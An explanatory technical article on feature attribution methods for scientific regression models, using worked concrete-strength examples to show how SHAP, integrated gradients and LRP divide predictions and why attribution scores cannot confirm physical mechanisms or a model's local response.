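# Explaining neural-network regression models in science and engineering: what feature attribution shows and how to check it

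## Why scientists and engineers explain their regression models

In machine learning, a regressor is a trained model that predicts a quantity on a continuous scale instead of a category. In science and engineering, that quantity usually has a physical unit, such as the strength of a concrete in megapascals (MPa) or the power of a wind turbine in kilowatts. The model's inputs are called features, though materials scientists often call them descriptors. The most accurate regressors tend to have too many parameters for anyone to tell from them why the model made a particular prediction. Researchers therefore apply a second method to the trained model, which scores each feature for its part in the prediction. They then cite the scores as a reason to trust the model, or as evidence about the material or machine itself.

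### Regressors and how researchers test them

Materials scientists have used neural networks this way for thirty-five years. Lookman, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Materials Informatics*, trace the practice to 1991, when Ghaboussi and colleagues trained a network on data from plain concrete under load. The network took six inputs (two stresses, two strains and two stress increments) and predicted the two strain increments that followed. The group trained it on the first four loading cycles and tested it on the fifth. Later in the decade, Bhadeshia and MacKay predicted the toughness of steel welds from fourteen inputs, including alloy composition and temperature.

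Each row of a dataset lists the features of one sample or experiment and the measured value of the target. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and training adjusts the weights in small steps to shrink the gap between predicted and measured values. A tree ensemble combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts rows by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the water-to-binder ratio is below 0.4, and outputs a number for the group where a row ends up. Random forests average trees that grow independently, while XGBoost adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors that remain.

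Features vary widely. Peivaste, Belouettar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering*, sort the common representations of materials into compositional, structural, image-based and language-inspired ones. For an alloy, the features may be the fraction of each element and processing details such as hours of ageing. A crystal can be represented as a graph whose nodes are atoms. Engineers also use sensor readings, such as wind speed at a turbine, or flow fields, which give the velocity at every point of a grid.

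Neural networks are the natural choice for images, graphs and fields, but much experimental data comes as small tables, on which tree-based models are hard to outperform. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* that most datasets in machine-learning studies of concrete hold fewer than 500 records. In *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning*, Mahdian, Ender and Pardy (2026) fitted 21 models to 96 experiments on electrospinning, which uses a high voltage to draw a polymer solution into very thin fibres. Tree ensembles performed best, and the neural networks were less accurate and less stable. Much of the evidence about explanations therefore comes from tree-based models. Explanation methods that need a network's gradients do not apply to these models, but the question of what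 an attribution score can prove is the same for trees and networks.

A model with enough parameters can fit its training rows almost perfectly and still fail on new ones. Researchers therefore hold some rows out of training and measure the error there. One common summary, root mean square error, gives the typical size of a miss in the target's own unit. Another is the coefficient of determination,

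$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is a measured value, $\hat y_i$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average measurement. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always answers with the average scores 0. In five-fold cross-validation the data fall into five parts, and each part serves once as the test set. The electrospinning tree ensembles came close to an $R^2$ of 0.9 on this test.

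A model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which rows are held out. The concrete study by Li and colleagues used nearly 9,000 records from published papers and first tested models on a random fifth of them. In a harder test, the team trained models only on plain cement and on blends with one substitute, such as fly ash, then predicted the strength of mixtures with two or three substitutes. The error of XGBoost, their best model, rose above 14 MPa, in a database where the average strength is 47 MPa. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) makes a similar comparison for the work function, the energy needed to pull an electron out of a surface. One of its tests holds out every surface of a given material at once, because a random split can put one surface of a crystal in the training set and a nearly identical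 one in the test set.

### Local and global scores

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Feature attribution is the kind that gives each feature a score. Suppose a model predicts a yield strength of 210 MPa for one magnesium alloy, and its average prediction is 180 MPa. An attribution method might divide the 30 MPa difference into +25 for fine grains, +10 for gadolinium and −5 for zinc. These scores are called local because they concern one prediction.

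A global score describes the model over a whole dataset. The usual method, which Mahdian and colleagues follow, is to average the absolute values of the local scores. If grain size contributes +25 for one alloy and −25 for another, its global score is 25, so the ranking shows how much a feature moves predictions but not in which direction. *Accurate predictive model of band gap with selected important features* (2025) defines another global score, permutation importance, as the increase in prediction error when a feature's values are shuffled across the rows. Calculating that error requires comparing predictions with measurements. Averaging local scores requires no measurements of the target, so a badly wrong model will still produce a tidy ranking.

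In materials science, the local scores nearly always come from SHAP, a family of methods that estimates a feature's average effect on the output over all orders in which features can be added. *From prediction to understanding* (2026), a review of more than 140 publications on explanation methods in materials science, calls SHAP the field's "gold standard" because it is so dominant. The review sees this dominance as both a concern and an opportunity, and lists how to evaluate and trust explanations among the open questions. SHAP is widely cited outside the field too. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) puts the combined citations of SHAP and LIME, an older method that fits a simple linear model around one prediction, at over 100,000.

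### The argument from agreement

Researchers want these scores for several reasons. *Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Materials Science and Chemistry* mentions finding faults in a model, building trust in its predictions and spotting unexpected correlations that might be worth investigating. To build trust, researchers often argue that a model has learned the physics because it predicts held-out data well and its most important features are the ones a specialist would have named. The supplement to the concrete study makes this argument in one sentence, describing the SHAP results as "consistent with established domain knowledge, indicating that the model captures physically meaningful trends".

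A magnesium study from October 2026 shows how routine explaining a model has become. In *Machine learning—enabled design of sustainable alloys considering real-world constraints*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected data on 827 magnesium alloys, tried ten algorithms and chose a weighted combination of XGBoost and random forest, which they call the physics-informed ensemble (PIE). It contains no neural network. They used it to predict the strength of over a million hypothetical alloys, then made and tested two. They also report using SHAP and a sensitivity analysis to "confirm that the PIE model captures the strengthening mechanisms".

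Both premises are weaker here than they look. According to the methods section, the team reserved 10% of the data for final validation but also fitted the weighted combination on that same 10%, so those rows cannot test the model independently. The team also designed the descriptors to reflect known mechanisms and added strength estimates from empirical equations to the features, so some of the agreement with those mechanisms was present before training.

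### Three claims about grain size

The magnesium team singles out grain size as one of the important features. A metal consists of small crystals, or grains, and finer grains generally make it stronger. The Hall–Petch relation describes this effect as $\sigma_y = \sigma_0 + k/\sqrt{d}$, where $\sigma_y$ is the yield strength, $d$ is the grain diameter, and $\sigma_0$ and $k$ are constants of the material. A researcher who sees a high SHAP score for grain size could make three different claims.

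The most modest claim is about the model, for example that it uses grain size when it predicts strength. The team can check this without making an alloy. Its sensitivity analysis varies one input, holds the others fixed and plots the prediction. But a model can use a feature without needing it. In the concrete study, SHAP placed the binder's calcium oxide content among the most influential features, yet XGBoost predicted almost as well without any of the chemical and physical descriptors, presumably because the mixture proportions carry much of the same information.

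The next claim is about association, for example that magnesium alloys with finer grains tend to be stronger. The evidence for this claim must include measurements, and the claim must state which other features are held fixed in the comparison. *Null importance* (2026) builds a framework on this point, asking researchers to define what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant before they call it important. SHAP can mislead here in two ways, because a model may rely on a pattern that does not hold in new data, and it may also ignore a feature that matters. *Trying to Outrun Causality with Machine Learning* (2022) demonstrates the second failure with key variables that appear unimportant in the explanations, and concludes that such explanations cannot reliably establish even correlations.

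An alloy designer wants a causal claim, such as that refining an alloy's grains while keeping everything else the same will make it stronger. But the deformation that changes grain size during processing, as in forging, also changes other things in the metal. A model trained on composition and microstructure but not forging may attribute the effects of those other changes to grain size. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes when one kind of explanation, a curve of the average prediction as one feature varies, shows an average causal effect. The model must perform well, and the remaining features must be a valid adjustment set, meaning roughly that holding them fixed removes every non-causal link between the feature and the target. Judging whether they are a valid adjustment set requires knowledge of metallurgy, because computations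 on the model can't settle it. For grain size, decades of experiments and a theory of how grain boundaries obstruct deformation already support the causal claim well, and the SHAP score adds very little to that evidence.

### What agreement is worth

An expected feature ranking is evidence for a model to the extent that a right model is more likely to produce it than a wrong one. The electrospinning study suggests that wrong models produce it very often. All 21 models ranked solution concentration first, as a specialist would expect, since concentration controls how viscous the solution is. These included linear models of middling accuracy and the unstable neural networks. The models disagreed about the lower ranks, where flow rate came anywhere from moderately important to last. With only four features, a random ranking would put the expected one first a quarter of the time, and a wrong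 model is even more likely to do so when the association is strong enough for almost any fitting method to pick up.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that better models and better explanations would not close the gap between explaining a model and explaining the phenomenon it predicts. Accuracy is the match between the model's outputs and outcomes in the world, and faithfulness is the match between the explanation and the model. Neither depends on the structure of the phenomenon. They imagine two models, one that uses a genuine feature and another that uses a proxy that tracks it in every population anyone can test. The two make identical predictions, so validation cannot distinguish them. Even a model that is right on every possible input may compute its answers differently from the way nature produces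 the outcomes. A faithful explanation would then describe the model's computation, and a scientist who took it as a description of the natural process would be wrong.

Oh and Jin accept attributions as a source of candidate hypotheses, provided that theory, evidence from better-understood systems or an experiment supports them. They object to treating a model's accuracy and a faithful explanation as that support. This does not require certainty, which no method in science reaches.

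In *The seduction of correlation*, Colombo (2026) worries more broadly that predictive accuracy will replace understanding in materials physics. Colombo takes understanding to mean grasping the mechanisms behind a material's behaviour. Physicists have traditionally sought these mechanisms by deriving consequences from a mathematical theory and testing them, whereas data-driven models start from regularities in a dataset. Building physical laws into the training does not fully reassure Colombo, because the laws may steer the fit toward workable solutions without explaining anything.

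Colombo also doubts whether the results of such models are falsifiable, but this doubt seems overstated for regression. A tensile test can directly refute a predicted yield strength of 300 MPa. The explanation is much harder to refute. "The model captures the strengthening mechanisms" rules out no particular measurement unless someone adds how the strength should respond when only the grain size changes.

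A surprising ranking is just as hard to interpret. It may come from an effect that specialists had missed or from a fault in the data or the model, and the score looks the same in both cases. Researchers who accept expected rankings as confirmation and dismiss surprising ones as noise will learn nothing from either. The electrospinning team says that flow rate's unstable rank may reflect a weak physical role or just the small dataset.

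The best reason to use attribution is that it can expose faults that error metrics miss. Oh and Jin recount a study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), who trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. (These were classifiers, but a regressor can fail in the same way.) The networks did well on held-out images but lost about half their performance at new hospitals. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the output, showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label left and right and on the edges of the image. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and such details revealed the source. To check that the markers affected the output, the team swapped them between images of infected and uninfected patients. This changed the predictions much more than swapping random patches of the same size.

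Testing on randomly held-out images could not have revealed this flaw, because those images had it too. The maps revealed it, but only to people who knew that a marker is not a symptom. A similar flaw would be harder to notice in a model of concrete strength. Suppose one laboratory in a pooled database makes unusually strong mixtures and also tests unusually small specimens. A model could use specimen size as a proxy for the laboratory, and SHAP would rank specimen size highly. A specialist might well accept that ranking, because specimen size does affect measured strength.

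## How a continuous prediction is divided among its inputs

A model of concrete with only two features is enough to show where attribution scores come from. Suppose a regressor predicts compressive strength in MPa from the cement content $c$ and the water content $w$, both in kilograms per cubic metre, and that training has produced this function:

$$f(c,w) = 40 + 0.1(c-300) - 0.2(w-180) - 0.001(c-300)(w-180).$$

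More cement raises the prediction and more water lowers it. The last term is an interaction that makes an extra kilogram of cement add less strength in a wetter mix. The model predicts 40 MPa for a mix with 300 kg of cement and 180 kg of water, and 44 MPa for a mix with 400 kg and 200 kg. An attribution method compares the second mix with the first, called the reference input or baseline, and divides the extra 4 MPa between cement and water.

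Changing only the cement would raise the prediction from 40 to 50 MPa, and changing only the water would lower it from 40 to 36 MPa. These effects add up to +6 MPa, but changing both raises the prediction by only 4 MPa. The difference of −2 MPa comes from the interaction between the two ingredients, so any way of splitting it between them is a convention.

### Scores from the gradient

Saliency is the gradient of the prediction with respect to each feature,

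$$s_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

at the input in question. For a neural network, software computes it with one forward pass, which produces the prediction, and one backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output to the inputs. At the 44 MPa mix, the saliency of cement is 0.08 MPa per kilogram and that of water is −0.3. These numbers describe how the prediction responds to a small change. They don't divide anything up, and they depend on the feature's unit (with cement in tonnes, its saliency would be 80). Saliency can also be close to zero for a feature that matters a great deal. If predicted strength levels off after some weeks of curing, an old specimen has almost no gradient with respect to age, even though curing accounts for most of its strength.

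Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value gives a score in the unit of the prediction. This method is called input times gradient:

$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

For the 44 MPa mix, it gives cement 32 and water −60. These odd numbers approximate a comparison with an all-zero input, a cubic metre of concrete containing neither cement nor water, for which the model predicts −8 MPa. Researchers usually standardise a network's features by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Zero then stands for the average state, as Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, so a researcher who never chose a reference input is still comparing with the average.

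A comparison with the 40 MPa mix instead multiplies the gradients by the differences of 100 kg for cement and 20 kg for water. Cement gets +8 MPa and water −6 MPa, which add up to 2 MPa instead of 4 MPa. Both gradients at the final mix include the full interaction, so this method subtracts its 2 MPa twice.

A method satisfies completeness if its scores always add up to the prediction minus the prediction at the reference input $x'$:

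$$\sum_i R_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Saliency does not have this property, and gradient times difference has it only in special cases, such as linear models.

### Switching features one at a time

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in game theory in 1953 as a way to share a payoff among cooperating players. To apply it to a model, we start at the reference input and switch the features to their actual values one by one. If cement switches first, the prediction rises from 40 to 50 and then falls to 44, so cement gets +10 and water gets −6. If water switches first, the prediction falls from 40 to 36 and then rises to 44, so water gets −4 and cement gets +8. Averaging over the two orders gives +9 for cement and −5 for water, which divides the interaction equally between them.

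With $d$ features, the average is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, and $S$ is a set of features already switched from their reference values to their actual values. The term $v(S)$ is the prediction at that point, with the other features still at their reference values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. In any one order, the changes in the prediction add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so the scores, which average these changes over all orders, have the same sum.

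*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, sets out Shapley's proof that only his rule meets four conditions. The scores must be complete, meaning that they add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Features with interchangeable roles must get equal scores, and a feature that never changes the prediction must get zero. The scores for a sum of two models must equal the sum of their scores. These conditions are reasonable, but they impose an additive account on a model that may not be additive. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls attributions "a kind of forced linearization of the function".

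The calculation also relies on predictions for artificial mixes, such as the one with the new cement content and the old water content. When features vary together, some of these mixes may be unrealistic. The section on concrete strength covers this problem and the conditional Shapley values meant to avoid it.

### Following a straight line

Integrated gradients changes all features together, in small steps along the straight line from the reference input to the actual input, and averages the gradient on the way:

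$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The gradient for cement falls steadily from 0.1 to 0.08 between the 40 MPa mix and the 44 MPa mix. Multiplying its average, 0.09, by the 100 kg increase in cement gives an attribution of +9 MPa. The gradient for water goes from −0.2 to −0.3 and averages −0.25, so the 20 kg increase in water gets −5 MPa. A computer approximates the integral with a sum, typically over 20 to 300 steps according to Sarpong and Commey.

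Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The prediction at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $x'$ to $x$ is $g(\alpha) = f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))$. By the chain rule, $g'(\alpha)$ is the sum over all features of $(x_i-x'_i)$ times the partial derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_i$ at that point. Integrating $g'$ from 0 to 1 gives $f(x)-f(x')$, and integrating the sum term by term gives the sum of the scores, so the two are equal.

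The same argument works for any smooth or piecewise smooth path between the two mixes. Increasing the cement first and then the water gives scores of +10 for cement and −6 for water, which also add up to 4. Completeness therefore determines the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give the same scores for the concrete mix because the interaction is a simple product, but for other functions they can differ widely.

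### Passing the prediction back through a network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses a network's internal activations. It starts with the prediction at the output and moves back one layer at a time. Each neuron $k$ divides the relevance $R_k$ it has received among the neurons $j$ that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed to its input:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\,R_k,$$

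where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_{jk}$ is the weight connecting it to neuron $k$. If a neuron has relevance 8 and its two inputs contributed 6 and −2, they receive 12 and −4. When the contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the shares explode, so a common variant adds a small constant to the denominator.

This rule preserves the total relevance from layer to layer if the network has no biases (constants that neurons add to their weighted sums) or the rule leaves them out. If the denominator includes biases, part of the relevance goes to them instead of to the features. The preserved total is the whole prediction $f(x)$, so the basic rule doesn't require the user to choose a reference input. If the network has no biases and its neurons are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, the rule gives the same scores as input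 times gradient.

Several LRP rules favour positive contributions, and one passes back only positive contributions. These rules became popular for image classifiers, where the aim is to find evidence for a class. Higgs and colleagues warn that the rules can distort explanations in regression, because an input that lowers a predicted temperature is as physically meaningful as one that raises it.

| Method | Cement | Water | Sum (should be 4) | Cost for one prediction |
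|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.08 MPa per kg | −0.3 MPa per kg | not applicable | one forward and one backward pass |
| Gradient times difference | +8 MPa | −6 MPa | 2 | one forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | +9 MPa | −5 MPa | 4 | one pass each way per step |
| Exact Shapley value | +9 MPa | −5 MPa | 4 | up to $2^d$ predictions per reference input |
| LRP | depends on the network | depends on the network | total is $f(x)$ if the rule omits biases | one forward and one backward pass |

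The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of features, but it can be manageable for small tables. Eight features give 256 subsets to evaluate, and 20 give about a million. In *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026), the standard program for enumerating subsets ran out of GPU memory with more than 20 features. The paper's own method computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds for whole groups of subsets at once. It found exact values for a network with $2^{25}$ subsets in about five minutes. For a network with $2^{60}$, it narrowed each score to within 10% of the network's output, though it failed on three other datasets.

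TreeSHAP is a fast algorithm that computes exact Shapley values for tree ensembles. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists exact algorithms for Gaussian processes and some other models, and each algorithm uses the structure of its model. For neural networks, most researchers estimate the values from a sample of input orders or subsets. Boetius and colleagues note that a single run of such an estimator does not show how much the estimates would vary between runs.

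### Units and comparisons in regression

Researchers developed many of these methods for classifiers and then applied them to regressors unchanged. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) argues against this practice and identifies two properties of regression that need separate treatment.

A classifier's raw score has no physical meaning, so users tend to look only at which features rank highest. A regressor predicts megapascals or kilowatts, and a complete method gives scores in the same unit, which an engineer can use in further calculations. However, completeness has to come from the method itself, not from rescaling the scores afterwards. If scores of +8 and −6 should add up to 4, doubling them to +16 and −12 gives the right total, but the new scores describe the model even less well than the old ones.

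The other is that regression has no class boundary. Explaining why a classifier labels an image "cat" involves a built-in comparison with the point where the output switches from "no cat" to "cat". A prediction of 44 MPa has no such point, so the user has to choose what to compare it with. If the reference for the same concrete mix and model is now a mix with 500 kg of cement and 200 kg of water, which has a predicted strength of 52 MPa, cement gets −8 MPa and water gets 0. Cement raised the predicted strength compared with a lean mix and lowered it compared with a rich one, and both statements are correct.

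Letzgus and colleagues illustrate the point with an auction in which the item goes to the highest bidder. One person bids 1,100 and another 900, so the model predicts a price of 1,100. Compared with a price of zero, each bidder deserves roughly half the credit, and the Shapley values are 650 and 450. But if the seller would not have sold for less than 1,000, the seller wants to know who is responsible for the extra 100, and only the first bidder is. A classifier trained to predict whether the price exceeds 1,000 would not answer this question reliably, because many different functions cross 1,000 at the same bids and most of them give wrong prices elsewhere.

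Two complete methods can also give very different attributions in the auction example. The first bid is higher all along the straight line from zero to the actual bids, so integrated gradients gives the first bidder all 1,100 and the second nothing.

Choosing a reference value, such as 1,000 in the auction or 40 MPa for concrete, does not determine the scores, because many inputs can produce the same prediction. The concrete model also predicts 40 MPa for a mix with 400 kg of cement and about 213 kg of water. With that mix as the reference, cement gets 0 and water gets +4, whereas water got −5 with the original reference. Letzgus and colleagues suggest either averaging over many reference inputs that produce the desired value, which takes more computation, or clipping the function at the reference value so that the old reference input remains usable. In the auction, clipping gives the scores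 the seller wanted, 100 and 0.

SHAP users typically supply a sample of training rows as the reference, which is equivalent to averaging the scores over those rows. This avoids dependence on one arbitrary row but can hide large differences between the scores. If the sample were the 40 MPa and 52 MPa mixes, cement would get +0.5, the average of +9 and −8, and a reader might conclude that the model hardly uses cement.

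### One temperature map, four comparisons

*Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) uses a climate problem to test the effect of the reference input. The data are 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 from a single climate model. A neural network takes a map of one year's temperatures from one simulation and predicts that year's global mean temperature, averaged over all 80 simulations. To do this well, it must pick out the warming that the simulations share and ignore natural fluctuations such as El Niño. The network is small, with hidden layers of eight and five neurons, and its typical error on held-out simulations was about 0.07 °C.

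The team then explained one prediction, 15.4 °C for a map of 2022, using four reference inputs:

| Reference input | Prediction there | Sum of scores | Where the scores are largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | the tropics and subtropics |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | the Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, the Southern Ocean and the northern Pacific |
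| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | the northern Pacific and the Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | mostly the regions that stood out against 1850–1880, with negative scores |

The zero map is a common default, but nothing like it occurs in the simulations. Its scores mostly show that the warm low latitudes are why the Earth is not at 0 °C. The other three references are all defensible, and each gives a different explanation of the same prediction: why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century, slightly cooler than 2025, or much cooler than the end of this century. The explanations are not arbitrary, since the comparisons with the nineteenth century and the end of this century highlight much the same places, with opposite signs. The Arctic gets low scores in both despite its strong warming, perhaps because its temperature fluctuates too much from year to year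 to be a reliable predictor.

Mamalakis and colleagues compared integrated gradients with Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values by working through a network piece by piece. With the same reference input, the two methods gave almost identical maps. The team attributes this agreement to the simple network and the nearly linear task, so it may not hold for larger models. Still, the result shows that two published explanations may disagree solely because their reference inputs differ, and geoscience papers at the time rarely reported those inputs.

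### Giving LRP a reference value

The basic form of LRP has no reference for the user to set. Subtracting 1,000 from a network's output changes only the bias of the last neuron, which hardly affects how LRP distributes relevance among the inputs. Letzgus and colleagues offer two solutions.

Retraining means fitting a new network to the original network's output minus the reference value, using mainly examples in the range of interest. The output bias stays frozen, since the new network could otherwise match its targets by shifting that one number. However, the new network may use the features differently from the original.

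Restructuring rewrites the network's last layers without any training. In the auction, a small network can compute the price from two active neurons, one holding the sum of the bids (2,000) and the other their difference (200). The output adds half of each, so 1,000 of the predicted price passes through the sum and only 100 through the difference. Restructuring lowers both activations by the same amount and uses the lowered values as the reference. The amount, here 100, is chosen so that the reference produces an output of 1,000. The sum and the difference then contribute 50 each to the remaining 100 of the prediction, so the difference carries much more weight than before. A further step rewrites each shifted neuron as three ordinary ones so that LRP can pass through them. The predictions change only by the subtracted reference value. The method works only when the network ends in a ReLU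 layer followed by a linear one.

The team tested both methods on five small datasets, measuring how far the scores were from Shapley values. Restructuring reduced that distance by about 22% and retraining by 17%, compared with rescaling the ordinary LRP scores. The gains are modest, and they show closer agreement with another attribution method, which itself depends on a convention.

A test on molecules shows the risk of retraining. Researchers trained SchNet, a graph network, to predict the energy needed to separate a molecule into atoms, then retrained it with a typical energy per atom as the reference. To a chemist, the new explanations were better because they assigned more of the energy to bonds and made stronger bonds stand out. When the researchers stretched one bond of a molecule, the retrained model's scores clearly marked the place, while the original model's scores barely changed.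 But the two models also predicted different energy changes for the stretched molecule, 2.46 and 1.45 electronvolts, although their average errors on ordinary molecules were below 0.02 electronvolts. The clearer explanations may therefore partly describe behavior that the original model did not have.

*XpertAI* (Letzgus, Müller and Montavon, 2024) instead splits the output into bands and lets the user request an explanation of selected bands, such as the part of a prediction above 50. In one example, a network predicts the ratings of Spanish red wines. Price was the most important feature for distinguishing an excellent wine from a bad one, but other features related to quality became much more important when excellent wines were compared with good ones.

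### Transformed targets

Researchers often train a model on the logarithm of a quantity that spans several orders of magnitude, such as a conductivity or a reaction rate. The scores then add up to a difference in the logarithm, not in the original unit. If the concrete model predicted the natural logarithm of strength, the Shapley values would be +0.212 for cement and −0.117 for water, which add up to 0.095, the logarithm of 44/40.

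A difference between logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so each score corresponds to a factor. Cement multiplies the predicted strength by 1.236 and water by 0.890, for a combined factor of 1.1. *X-SHAP* (Bouneder, Léo and Lachapelle, 2020) presents an explanation method based on such factors for fields like insurance, where effects often multiply.

The factors do not convert into separate amounts in MPa, because the effect of each depends on the strength it multiplies. Applied to 40 MPa, the cement factor adds 9.4 MPa (23.6%) and the water factor subtracts 4.4 MPa (11.0%). These sum to +5.0 MPa, but applying both factors together raises the prediction by only 4 MPa. After the water factor has reduced the prediction to 35.6 MPa, the same cement factor adds only 8.4 MPa.

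The logarithmic transformation also changes the baseline when the reference is a set of inputs. For reference predictions of 1 and 100, the ordinary average is 50.5, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, 10. A researcher who describes the log-scale scores as "compared with the average prediction" would here misstate the baseline by a factor of about five.

Letzgus and colleagues recommend predicting in the original unit. Standardising the target is harmless because it only shifts and rescales the predictions. Multiplying the scores by the standard deviation restores the unit. If a model was trained on logarithms, a researcher can convert its predictions back to the original unit and apply the attribution method to the converted output. In the concrete example, this gives +9 and −5 again. For a quantity like a reaction rate, though, it may be more natural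 to report factors, as long as the researcher calls them factors.

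## What attribution scores cannot establish

Suppose a model of concrete strength gives a score of +10 MPa to superplasticiser, an additive that makes fresh concrete flow with less water. An engineer will probably want to know whether adding more would raise the predicted strength further. They cannot tell from the score alone, because it compares the actual mix with a reference mix, not with a mix containing more superplasticiser. Two mathematical results show how badly scores can mislead people about how a model responds to a feature, so they affect even the most modest of the three claims, the claim about the model. Another result, about features that help a model without being related to the target, undermines claims about association and cause.

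### Opposite responses with the same score

In the simplest case, the predicted strength is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature. The table gives the superplasticiser term, in MPa, for three such models. The term varies linearly between the listed dosages. The actual mix contains 6 kg of superplasticiser per cubic metre, and the reference mix contains none.

| Dosage (kg per m³) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
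|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 (actual mix) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Score | +10 | +10 | −5 |

Here, an attribution method is linear if a feature's score in such a sum depends only on that feature's term. If the method is also complete, the score equals the term at 6 kg minus the term at 0 kg. SHAP and integrated gradients are linear and complete, so both give the scores in the last row. An engineer who adds superplasticiser because its score is positive would raise the predicted strength in model A but lower it in model B. In model C the score is negative, but adding superplasticiser would raise the predicted strength.

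Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for every combination of local response and score, some model has both. Their construction fixes the response within some distance of the actual input and attaches a straight line outside that range. They choose the line's slope so that the average prediction over the reference data equals the prediction at the input minus the desired score. Completeness requires the scores to sum to the difference between these two predictions, so the feature receives the desired score.

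Therefore, no rule for interpreting scores can be reliable for all these models. Models A and B have the same scores, so any rule has the same probability $p$ of concluding, for either model, that the prediction rises with dosage. The rule is right about A with probability $p$ and about B with probability $1-p$, so its average accuracy over the two models is $1/2$, the same as tossing a coin.

The proof makes two assumptions. First, some of the reference data must lie outside the range where the user wants to know the response, which is nearly always true. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain the local response joined to straight lines elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition, but linear models do not. For a model known to be linear, dividing the score by the feature's distance from the reference gives the exact slope. The proof covers the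 usual form of SHAP, which fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, and leaves the conditional form for future work.

SHAP and integrated gradients give zero to a feature that never changes the prediction, so a non-zero score does show that the prediction depends on the feature somewhere. But a score of zero does not show that the model ignores the feature. If the term in model C were 10 instead of 15 at zero dosage, the score would be 0, but the prediction would still rise by 2 MPa per kilogram around the actual mix. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that wrongly took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's estimate of survival.

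### How often trained networks show the problem

The theorem needs only one bad pair of models, so it doesn't show how often scores mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues first examine this with random curves of the form $ax^n - x$, which are far simpler than a neural network, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. With $n=2$, an input of 1, and a reference that is equally likely to be −0.8 or +0.8, the score is $0.36a-1$ and the slope at the input is $2a-1$. These have opposite signs when $a$ is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time.

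The team also ran tests on eight standard datasets, three of images and five of tables on subjects such as the origin of wines and credit approval. Only one is a regression problem, predicting the age of abalone (a shellfish) from body measurements. For each dataset, the team trained ten neural networks and explained their predictions for 20 test examples. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to measure how the networks actually responded. They then checked whether they could tell from the scores if raising the feature raised the prediction, and if the prediction was unusually sensitive to it.

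SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method beat chance on images. The team suspects that networks trained on tabular data are often simple enough for a local slope to describe them well.

However, the test of direction used a crude rule, under which a score above some threshold means that raising the feature raises the prediction. This rule fails even for a linear model. If predicted strength rises by 2 MPa per kilogram everywhere, a mix with a below-average dosage still gets a negative score when the reference is the average mix. This failure may explain why integrated gradients generally did better when the reference was each feature's minimum instead of its average, since few inputs fall below the minimum. People do interpret scores by this rule, so the experiments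 are a fair test of common practice. But a more careful rule might do better, and one regression dataset is too little to estimate how often the problem affects models in science and engineering.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out, then running the model on suitable inputs. Predictions at 5, 6 and 7 kg distinguish model A from model B. If the change in input is small enough, the gradient is sufficient.

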